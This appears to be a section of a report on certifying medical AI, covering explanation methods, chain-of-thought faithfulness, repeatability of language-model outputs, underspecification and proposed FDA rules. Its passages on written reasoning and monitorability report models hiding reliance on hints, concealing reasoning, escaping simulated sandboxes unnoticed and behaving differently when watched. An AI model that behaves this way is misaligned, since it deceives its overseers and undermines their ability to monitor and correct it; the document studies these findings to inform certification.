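### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. It is still uncertain how lithium steadies a patient's mood. Doctors use these drugs because there is good evidence that they work. London thinks medical AI should likewise need proof of accuracy for a specified use, and that hospitals should not give up accuracy to get an explanation.

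He also warns that medical theories are often wrong. Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppress those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, Debra Echt and colleagues tested two of the drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. They reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular beats as doctors intended.

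The comparison with medicines has limits. A lithium tablet will be the same next year, and human kidneys will work much as they do now, but record software and the wording of patients' messages can change within months. Drugs also usually have to pass randomised trials on patients, whereas developers often test AI systems only on stored records. And although doctors lack an explanation of lithium's benefit, they do understand its main danger. The kidneys clear the drug, so failing kidneys let it build up, which is one reason for the blood test. It is more realistic to ask an AI developer to explain a system's main danger than to give a full account of the network.

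*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a dangerous rule that people could miss in a model they can't interpret. Researchers trained several models, including a neural network, to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A model made of readable rules learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home could have killed them. A random sample of the same records would have confirmed the rule. The neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule and others like it.

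London's argument is therefore strongest when the test measures what happens to patients under the new system. If the test data come from patients treated the old way, someone should examine what the model has learned from those data.

### Heatmaps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the parameters of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time, and drew the heatmaps again. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change when the parameters are randomized. Some methods passed this test, but others, such as Guided Backpropagation, kept producing much the same picture because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the photograph. People had found these pictures convincing because they expected the network to use those edges.

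An explanation method that passes a test may still mislead, and a faithful heatmap may not help its reader. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied the effect on readers in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

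The clinicians then saw predictions from AI models, and half of them also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the bias.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction with heatmap |
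|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. The interval runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so they may not have helped at all. The clinicians were making hypothetical decisions in an online survey, and training might have made them better at reading heatmaps. Still, a certifier should not approve a system on the assumption that doctors will notice its errors from the heatmap. Delseny and colleagues may be right that a reviewing doctor needs an explanation, but these heatmaps were not an adequate one.

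### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which looks much more like an explanation. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. It is "faithful" if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) gave an early reason to doubt models' explanations of their own answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

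Tamera Lanham and colleagues interfered with models' reasoning that same year, in experiments that *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises. They made models answer without reasoning, or they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is inserted, it probably wasn't using the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, although the 2026 paper's summary of their work reports the opposite trend.

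Newer models trained specifically to reason do somewhat better, but still not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned during training to earn points by following hints to wrong answers. They followed the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments they mentioned doing so in under 2%.

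Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's account of its reasoning with some of its internal workings. They asked it to add 36 and 59. One pathway inside the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The shoppers similarly explained their choice of stockings with reasons that had played no part in it.

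Hints and small sums are easy cases, though, because a model can deal with them without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. These findings suggest that a certifier can learn most from written reasoning when the problem is hard for the model, and renewing a routine prescription may not be hard.

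Researchers are developing better checks of written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that reaches the answer through the reasoning from information that goes directly from the prompt to the answer. It tests separately whether the reasoning is sufficient, meaning that it contains the information needed for the answer, and whether it is necessary, meaning that the model uses it. A pupil who copies the answer from the back of the book and then writes out correct working would pass the first test and fail the second.

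*Position* (2026) describes a check that would suit the prescription system. The tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the system wrote that it refused a renewal because the blood test was eight months old, the tester would change the date to last month and submit the request again. A second refusal would suggest that the stated reason was false or incomplete. The check needs no access to the network's internals, and a certifier could repeat it on thousands of requests.

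With access to a model's internals, a certifier might one day compare its written reasoning directly with its computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how meaning develops through the network's layers as the model writes, on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different traces. A certifier using this or any other method could not simply reuse a faithfulness score from another application. *Lie to Me* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning, as well as the model.

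### Models that are harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

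A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the earlier models that AISI tested. If reasoning is most faithful when a model has to write it down, there are now fewer tasks on which written reasoning can be relied on to be faithful.

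Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without instructions.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

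凤凰网科技 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. This is the most worrying result for a certifier, because random sampling cannot show how a system behaves when it is not being tested. Explanation would be most valuable here, but written reasoning, its most readable form, is becoming less dependable. A certifier who relies on it should test its faithfulness again for each new version, and should not assume that a more capable model will be easier to read. A system that can only renew or refer has far fewer ways to cause trouble than the agents in these experiments, which is an argument for keeping it that narrow.

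### A patient's right to reasons

If the system refuses a patient's renewal, she may want to know why, and the law may entitle her to an answer whether or not the system is certified. Certification covers how the system performs across many patients, so it does not explain the decision in her case.

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose forbidding high-risk AI until its provider has justified it to a licensing authority. Justifying a decision, unlike explaining it, requires proving that it meets an outside standard. A bank might explain exactly how its model turns down people from poor districts and still be unable to justify the rejections.

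The applicant would have to show that the system meets clear requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Malgieri and Pasquale use the principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to specify these requirements. For example, the applicant would need a lawful basis for using the data and could not collect more than is needed for the decision. The accuracy requirement covers the results as well as the data, so the applicant would also need evidence of the system's performance.

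They still require some explanation. Transparency is one of the GDPR principles, and they call it part of the justification "but not the main focus". The applicant must show that people will get meaningful information about the system's logic and its consequences, either in general terms or about their own case, depending on the risk. But they accept that giving the specific reasons for one decision by a deep network may be nearly impossible. Where explanations fall short, they want other safeguards, such as audits, human involvement and a right to contest the decision. Their licence seems to require a useful interpretation and proof of lawful, accurate performance, but not a causal account of the network.

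When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects people, the GDPR gives them the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", demand that a human step in, and contest the result. Delseny and colleagues complained in 2021 that the law did not say how complete the information had to be.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the explanation owed to a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A complete printout of a network's parameters would therefore fail this test, while a short, true statement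 about what would have changed the decision could pass.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right for people affected by certain high-risk uses. If they ask, the organisation using the system must tell them what role the AI played in its decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The developer must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. Only the developer's duty is part of conformity assessment. European law therefore requires some interpretability before approval, but not an explanation in Landgrebe's sense.

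These rights matter even when a system is very accurate. A patient who learns that the system found no recent blood test can point out that she had one last week at another hospital. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about airline passenger data, the Court of Justice warned that opaque AI could deprive people of an effective remedy in court, because they could not find out why it had singled them out. Winter, a legal commentator unconnected with the TÜV paper, also argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI must not become more capable by becoming less open to scrutiny.

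But good reasons for individual decisions do not make a system safe. The prescription system could give every refused patient a true reason and still approve one in fifty of the renewals it should have refused. Nobody would ask for an explanation of those approvals, because the patients got what they wanted.

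## Repeating, copying and retraining a system

Even a true reason for one decision is of limited use if the system might decide the same request differently tomorrow. Replicability covers three properties: the system gives the same output for the same request, it can be copied exactly, and training it again produces the same model. People who make replicability a condition of certification are often worried about the first. Exact copying matters more to a certificate, because without it patients would be using something that nobody had tested. Getting the same model from retraining is the least important of the three, at least until the company changes the system.

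### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Testers can also keep the random choices but make them repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates them.

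Neither setting guarantees the same answer, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of additions for every token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

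Rounding would not make results vary between runs if the computer always added numbers in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a graphics processor repeating the same matrix multiplication gets an identical result every time. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the batch's size. A patient's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

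The company sent a large language model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, including Feynman's date of birth. The next words gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8. After the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

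Both of those birthplaces are correct, but the variation can also change test scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. A certifier who used a few hard cases and one machine could pass or fail the same model by luck.

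Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) report the most recent measurements in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They had a small model choose the next token 32,640 times, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices (0.19%), and in every case the top two candidates had been nearly tied. If each choice carried the same independent risk, about 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the model's answers differed somewhere.

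They also found that batching altered the calculations in more than half of the steps with texts of 256 tokens, but in none with texts of 512 tokens. A tester who happened to use only 512-token patient files would miss the variation that a clinic with shorter files would see, and would conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable.

### What repeatability costs

The simplest fix is to process each request alone, but this makes a server far slower, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42*, which describes a system from Microsoft Research. Engineers have several other options that slow it less.

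| Fix | How it works | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition | The software adds in the same order whatever the batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests, in Thinking Machines Lab's test |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Finer rounding makes a swap between tokens much rarer | About twice the memory and computation, by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's estimate |
| Selective checking | The server works at full speed and recomputes only the steps at risk | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty put these at 8% to 18.6% of steps |
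| Extra training | The model learns to prefer its first choice more clearly | It lost 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy, and 38.1% of answers still differed |

Only the last of these changes the model itself, and it works least well. The others depend on engineering and money. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program that many organisations use to run language models. A company that runs its own model could therefore comply if a regulator demanded repeatability. It would need both a fixed seed, which controls the random choices, and software that gives the same result however requests are batched, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

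It is less clear whether a regulator should demand repeatability. It helps most after something has gone wrong. If the prescription system renews lithium for a patient with failing kidneys, investigators would want to replay the request, then change one field at a time. Winter and colleagues note that exact reproduction would require the company to store the inputs, which is easy to overlook when the input is a medical record that somebody has since updated.

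### Five runs instead of one

Repeatability is also different from reliability. Suppose two prescription systems each make the right decision 90% of the time. System A always fails on the same tenth of patients, perhaps because it misreads records from one brand of software. System B has a random 10% chance of error on every request. A certifier who runs each patient's file once will score both systems at about 90% and cannot tell them apart. Running every file five times would reveal the difference, because only System A would consistently fail on the same files.

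| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Right in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Right in most of the five runs | 90% | 99% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. Running the same 100 files five times gives the certifier less evidence than running files from 500 patients once. For System A, the four extra runs add no information about the failure rate.

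It isn't obvious which system is worse. System A makes errors on the same patients every time, so repeating its decisions wouldn't reduce them, but the company may be able to find out what those patients have in common and exclude them from the operating domain. System B could decide each request five times and use the majority decision, which would cut its errors from 10% to about 1% if the runs fail independently.

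System B has its own weakness because people can repeat a request. A patient with no recent blood test who submits the same request five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one wrongful renewal. The company could block repeated requests, or fix the seed so that repeating a request gives the same answer. But with a fixed seed, System B would still be wrong for about a tenth of patients, and it would give them the same wrong answer every time.

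*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing models to be deterministic. A single fixed answer can hide from a certifier how close the model came to giving another. Testing with many seeds is therefore a sensible precaution, even if the clinics will use only one. A certifier who can see the model's probabilities may also spot near ties. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures variation in such probabilities rather than in the finished text.

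Regulators have begun to consider repeated testing. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published ideas for assessing the competence of generative AI. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a post by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, the proposed tests include repeated runs, reworded prompts and reordered inputs.

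### What exact copying changes

Durand and colleagues would require a company to keep traceable records of the architecture, settings and weights (learned parameters) of the network in an aircraft's vision system, along with the data used to certify it. They argue that these records are enough to rebuild the model and check that it passes. A technician can confirm that a clinic has the right file by comparing hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file's contents and that change if anyone edits the file.

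The same model file may behave differently on different computers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's parameters were the same in all 12 set-ups. Durand and colleagues expect a similar problem when engineers move a network from the computers they developed it on to the smaller ones on board, because the conversion may round its parameters or merge its layers, so they calculate the certification results on the converted version. A certificate for the prescription system should name the hardware, number format and serving software, or the certifier should test the system across the range of set-ups that clinics will use.

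Once that is settled, one thorough test covers every copy, so a certifier could spend a hundred times as much testing one system as a board spends testing a candidate and still spend far less per clinic.

But any defect that the test misses is also present in every copy. If each of 1,000 doctors has an independent 1% chance of having a dangerous habit with lithium, about 10 will have it, and almost never more than 25. If 1,000 clinics instead run copies of one system, and that system has a 1% chance of an equally dangerous flaw, there is a 99% chance that no clinic has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases, but the worst case is far worse with the copies.

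Some of the usual protections also fail when clinics use copies of the same system. A pharmacist who doubts a doctor's prescription can ask another doctor, but a second copy of the system will probably repeat the first one's mistake. Withdrawing every copy at once would leave 1,000 clinics unable to handle renewals that day. A regulator therefore has reason to require a fallback, and to let the company supply only ten clinics before it supplies a thousand.

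### Training the same system again

Winter and colleagues ask a company for correct, clearly implemented methods that produce models which meet minimum performance requirements "in a statistically significant fashion". They do not require it to produce the same trained model twice, which would mean fixing the random seeds and accounting for rounding errors during training. Durand and colleagues go further in their own work and record everything needed to repeat the training, including the data, hardware, software versions, starting weights and seeds. But they regard most of these records as good internal practice that "might not be as critical" for certification.

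These positions fit different kinds of approval. If the certifier approves one finished model, copying the file is enough. If the certifier approves a company's method and lets the company release whatever it produces, the method must reliably produce acceptable models. But two models can look equally acceptable in a test and behave differently in use.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training method underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. In one of their examples, an epidemic forecast, early case counts show only how fast infections are growing, which depends on how many people each patient infects per day and how long each patient stays infectious. Suppose a patient infects 0.5 people a day for 4 days, or 0.35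 people a day for 10 days. Cases grow at the same rate at first, so the early data fit both possibilities equally well. But by the standard equations, infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 36% in the second.

Neural networks have far more parameters than this, so training data leave much more undecided. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the standard test, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures.

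They found similar differences in medical models. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training, yet their performance varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. A hospital that bought a new camera might therefore find that a retrained network did worse on the new camera's pictures than the network it replaced, although both had passed the same test. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions also varied more for some skin types than they did overall, though chance could explain most of the extra variation.

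More recent studies of language models have similar findings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small model, after extra training on the same data with the same settings, scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the random seed, the widest gap in the study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores about twice as much as the usual sampling error for a test of 1,000 questions, which was 3.4 percentage points either way. A 3-point gain that a company reports after retraining may therefore be due only to the seed.

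This may be less of a problem for larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that separately trained models gave to the next token. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. Their measure of disagreement was an average, however, so it could be low even if two models responded quite differently to a question about a rare combination of drugs.

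A retrained model therefore needs its own evidence, even if the company changed only the random seed. Winter and colleagues' rule is adequate only if the performance requirements cover the unusual conditions that matter, such as records from an unfamiliar clinic or patients over 90. The certifier should also ask how many models the company trained before it submitted one. If it trained 20 and picked the one with the best test score, that score probably overstates the model's performance, and the certifier will need new test cases.

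Training records become more useful when somebody finds a fault. If a hospital discovers that it mislabelled its lithium cases, the company can look up which versions were trained on them. Durand and colleagues would like the same records for the ready-made models that companies build on, though they note that large corporations usually develop these on very expensive computers. A small firm that sells a prescription system could not repeat that training even with perfect records.

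### Changes after approval

Such a firm will probably build its product on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies and that many products share. If the firm reaches the model over the internet, the supplier can replace the model overnight. The hashes of the clinic's own files would still match, but the clinic would no longer be using the system that the certifier tested.

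The firm can protect itself by pinning the version, which means the supplier agrees to keep running a named version until the firm chooses to move. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate this along with advance notice of changes. It has also suggested rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Repeatability makes this check much more sensitive. If the system always gives the same answer to the same file, a single different answer is a sign that something has changed. If its answers vary anyway, the firm has to look for a shift in the averages and could miss a small change for weeks. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI provides an identifier that helps customers track changes in its systems, and warns them that identical requests may get slightly different answers over time.

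Pinning only postpones the problem, because the supplier may eventually retire the old version and the firm will want to make its own improvements. The FDA handles planned changes through predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer describe certain future modifications when it first applies and then make them without a new application. The FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The EU's rule on changes that a provider specifies in advance works in much the same way.

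A plan for the prescription system might let the company retrain it every three months on new requests, provided that each new version passed the lithium tests and did no worse for any age group. It might also let the company add blood-pressure drugs from a stated list. It could hardly cover a switch to next year's foundation model, since nobody yet knows what that model will be like.

The FDA raised this difficulty in its August 2026 discussion paper. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a generative system may change through its prompts, safeguards or retrieved documents as well as its model, and that a manufacturer may struggle to specify such changes in advance. The FDA is considering options that range from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA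 Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA's accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and the agency took comments until 19 October.

One suggestion is to repeat the original tests after each change and compare the results with those from before approval. The certifier should compare the decisions file by file, because two versions with the same overall score can make different errors. For example, versions 3 and 4 might each get 100 of 10,000 test files wrong and score 99%. If they fail on the same files, the update has changed little that the test can detect, but if they fail on entirely different files, version 4 makes 100 errors that version 3 did not. If the system's answers vary between runs,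 the certifier should also run each version several times to separate the effect of the update from ordinary variation.

Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under current FDA quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative system's performance may drift without a distinct change. This could happen if a clinic took on many more elderly patients, for example. No change control plan would catch this drift, so the company also has to monitor results in use.

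The discussion paper also suggests that suppliers of foundation models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files on their models. Device makers could then refer to a file in their applications with the supplier's permission. In *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), Morrison Foerster, another law firm, compares this to an arrangement for medicines. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company that buys the capsules, but the FDA needs to know what is in them.

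According to Hall Render, a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the supplier's commitments about updates. The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective. But the FDA could avoid reviewing the same information for 30 devices that share one model, and if a defect were found in that model, the file would help the agency work out which devices might be affected.

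The weakness is that the files would be voluntary. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that suppliers may have "limited incentive to disclose" what they know. Device makers may account for only a small part of a supplier's business, and promising to announce every update could slow the rest of that business. A device maker that cannot get such a promise could run a model with published weights on its own computers, where no supplier can change it, but it would then have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

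## Examinations and supervised trials

A company could look for faults in its model the way medical boards look for weak candidates, by examining it and then watching it work under supervision. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should judge medical devices built on generative AI this way, which it calls a competency-based approach (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The agency reasons that testers could not try every possible request on a device that accepts free text, just as examiners do not test a doctor on every case that might come up.

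The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA has not said whether it already has the legal authority to take this approach. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

### How the FDA might test a device

The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. A device may only give information (such as a heart risk score), direct people (for instance, by urging them to go to hospital), act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

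More independent devices usually carry more risk, but the FDA's examples show that the possible harm can matter more than the independence. According to Innolitics, a device that only advises whether chest pain needs emergency care still ranks as high risk. A device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a device's risk rating. The FDA would also count sending everyone to hospital as harmful.

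The prescription system acts alone, so its place on the grid depends on the medicine. Renewing a skin cream by mistake rarely hurts anyone, but renewing lithium by mistake could kill the patient. A regulator could require more evidence for lithium, or the company could remove it from the list of medicines the system renews.

Companies cannot yet tell from the grid what to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of it would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, adds in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design products around those lines instead of the risks.

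Testing would start with benchmarking, which means running the device on many prepared cases away from patients. The FDA would test the finished device, not the foundation model on its own, and would choose from ten elements based on the device's use. The last column gives examples of how these elements could apply to the prescription system.

| Element | What the tests look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
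| Recognising danger | Emergencies caught in time, without false alarms | A lithium patient mentions vomiting and a tremor |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without needless refusals | A patient pleads for a higher dose |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Two records list different doses |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions and unsuitable drugs | The patient has started ibuprofen, which can raise lithium levels |
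| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and hasty conclusions | A patient reports "some side effects" and stops there |
| Handling numbers | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | The record gives a weight of 700 kg |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, pressure on the patient and misplaced trust | A patient who reads poorly needs to understand a referral |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and reordered information | The same file lists the medicines in a different order |
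| Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect or literacy | Two patients describe one symptom in different dialects |
| Acting safely through other software | Noticing errors, and asking a person before irreversible steps | The pharmacy link fails halfway through a renewal |

The company would fix its methods and pass marks in advance, although Lenz notes that the FDA does not explain how to derive a pass mark for a device whose outputs vary. The graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the foundation model. Automatic grading could save a lot of money. Innolitics suggests having people grade 1,000 reports and then training a model to grade the other 9,000. But Badano, a scientist at the FDA's device centre, warned of leakage between models, according to an FDA summary of his talk. For example, a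 grader built on the same foundation model as the device may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

Good results on prepared cases would not always be enough, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm them in conditions closer to real care. They range roughly from the least patient exposure to the most.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on old requests from real patients and compares its decisions with a reference.
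2. In a shadow deployment, the device handles today's requests, but the staff and patients never see its decisions.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which decisions came from the device.
5. In a prospective study, patients use the device and researchers follow what happens to them. This may be a randomised trial.

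The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study, but each cheaper method has limits. Old records can contain misleading patterns, like the one that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. A shadow deployment uses current requests but cannot show how patients react to the device's advice, because they never receive it.

Many requests have no single right answer. For these, Innolitics quotes the FDA as suggesting a comparison with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a device passes. Suppose five doctors each judge 80% of difficult renewals correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote would be right 94% of the time, so a system that is right 88% of the time would be more accurate than the typical doctor but less accurate than the panel. Real doctors share some of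 their mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the panel and the typical doctor.

The median clinician is the fairer comparison if the patient would otherwise see one ordinary doctor. A regulator could still set a higher standard for a system that will replace thousands of doctors, since every copy makes the same mistakes.

### Monitoring after release

Once a device is in use, the company could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real decisions, and watch for gradual changes in performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for such monitoring. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly favours this trade, partly because a study before release examines one fixed version and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant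 to make them.

Caution is warranted because reviewing a sample can miss rare harms. Suppose the prescription system handles 50,000 renewals a month, 50 of them harmful, and clinicians review a random 500. They have a 61% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. Reviews on this scale would soon show that a system had become much worse, but could take months to show that it was never safe enough to release.

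The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that none on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics names one exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to converse with patients, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises. Its clearance is therefore weak evidence that the FDA would approve a system that makes its own decisions.

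The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a post by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Provider groups say developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The telemedicine group ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and asks for joint federal and state "sandboxes" for trying devices, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

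The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test how well a device performs specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs a doctor, without implying that it has general competence like a person's. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pass the tests, but its objection has some merit.

### What a score shows

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Doctors' examination scores are modestly linked to their patients' outcomes, but those links may not hold for AI, so a certifier would need a similar study of AI systems. It might test 20 systems that renew prescriptions, then check whether those with higher scores made fewer harmful renewals in use.

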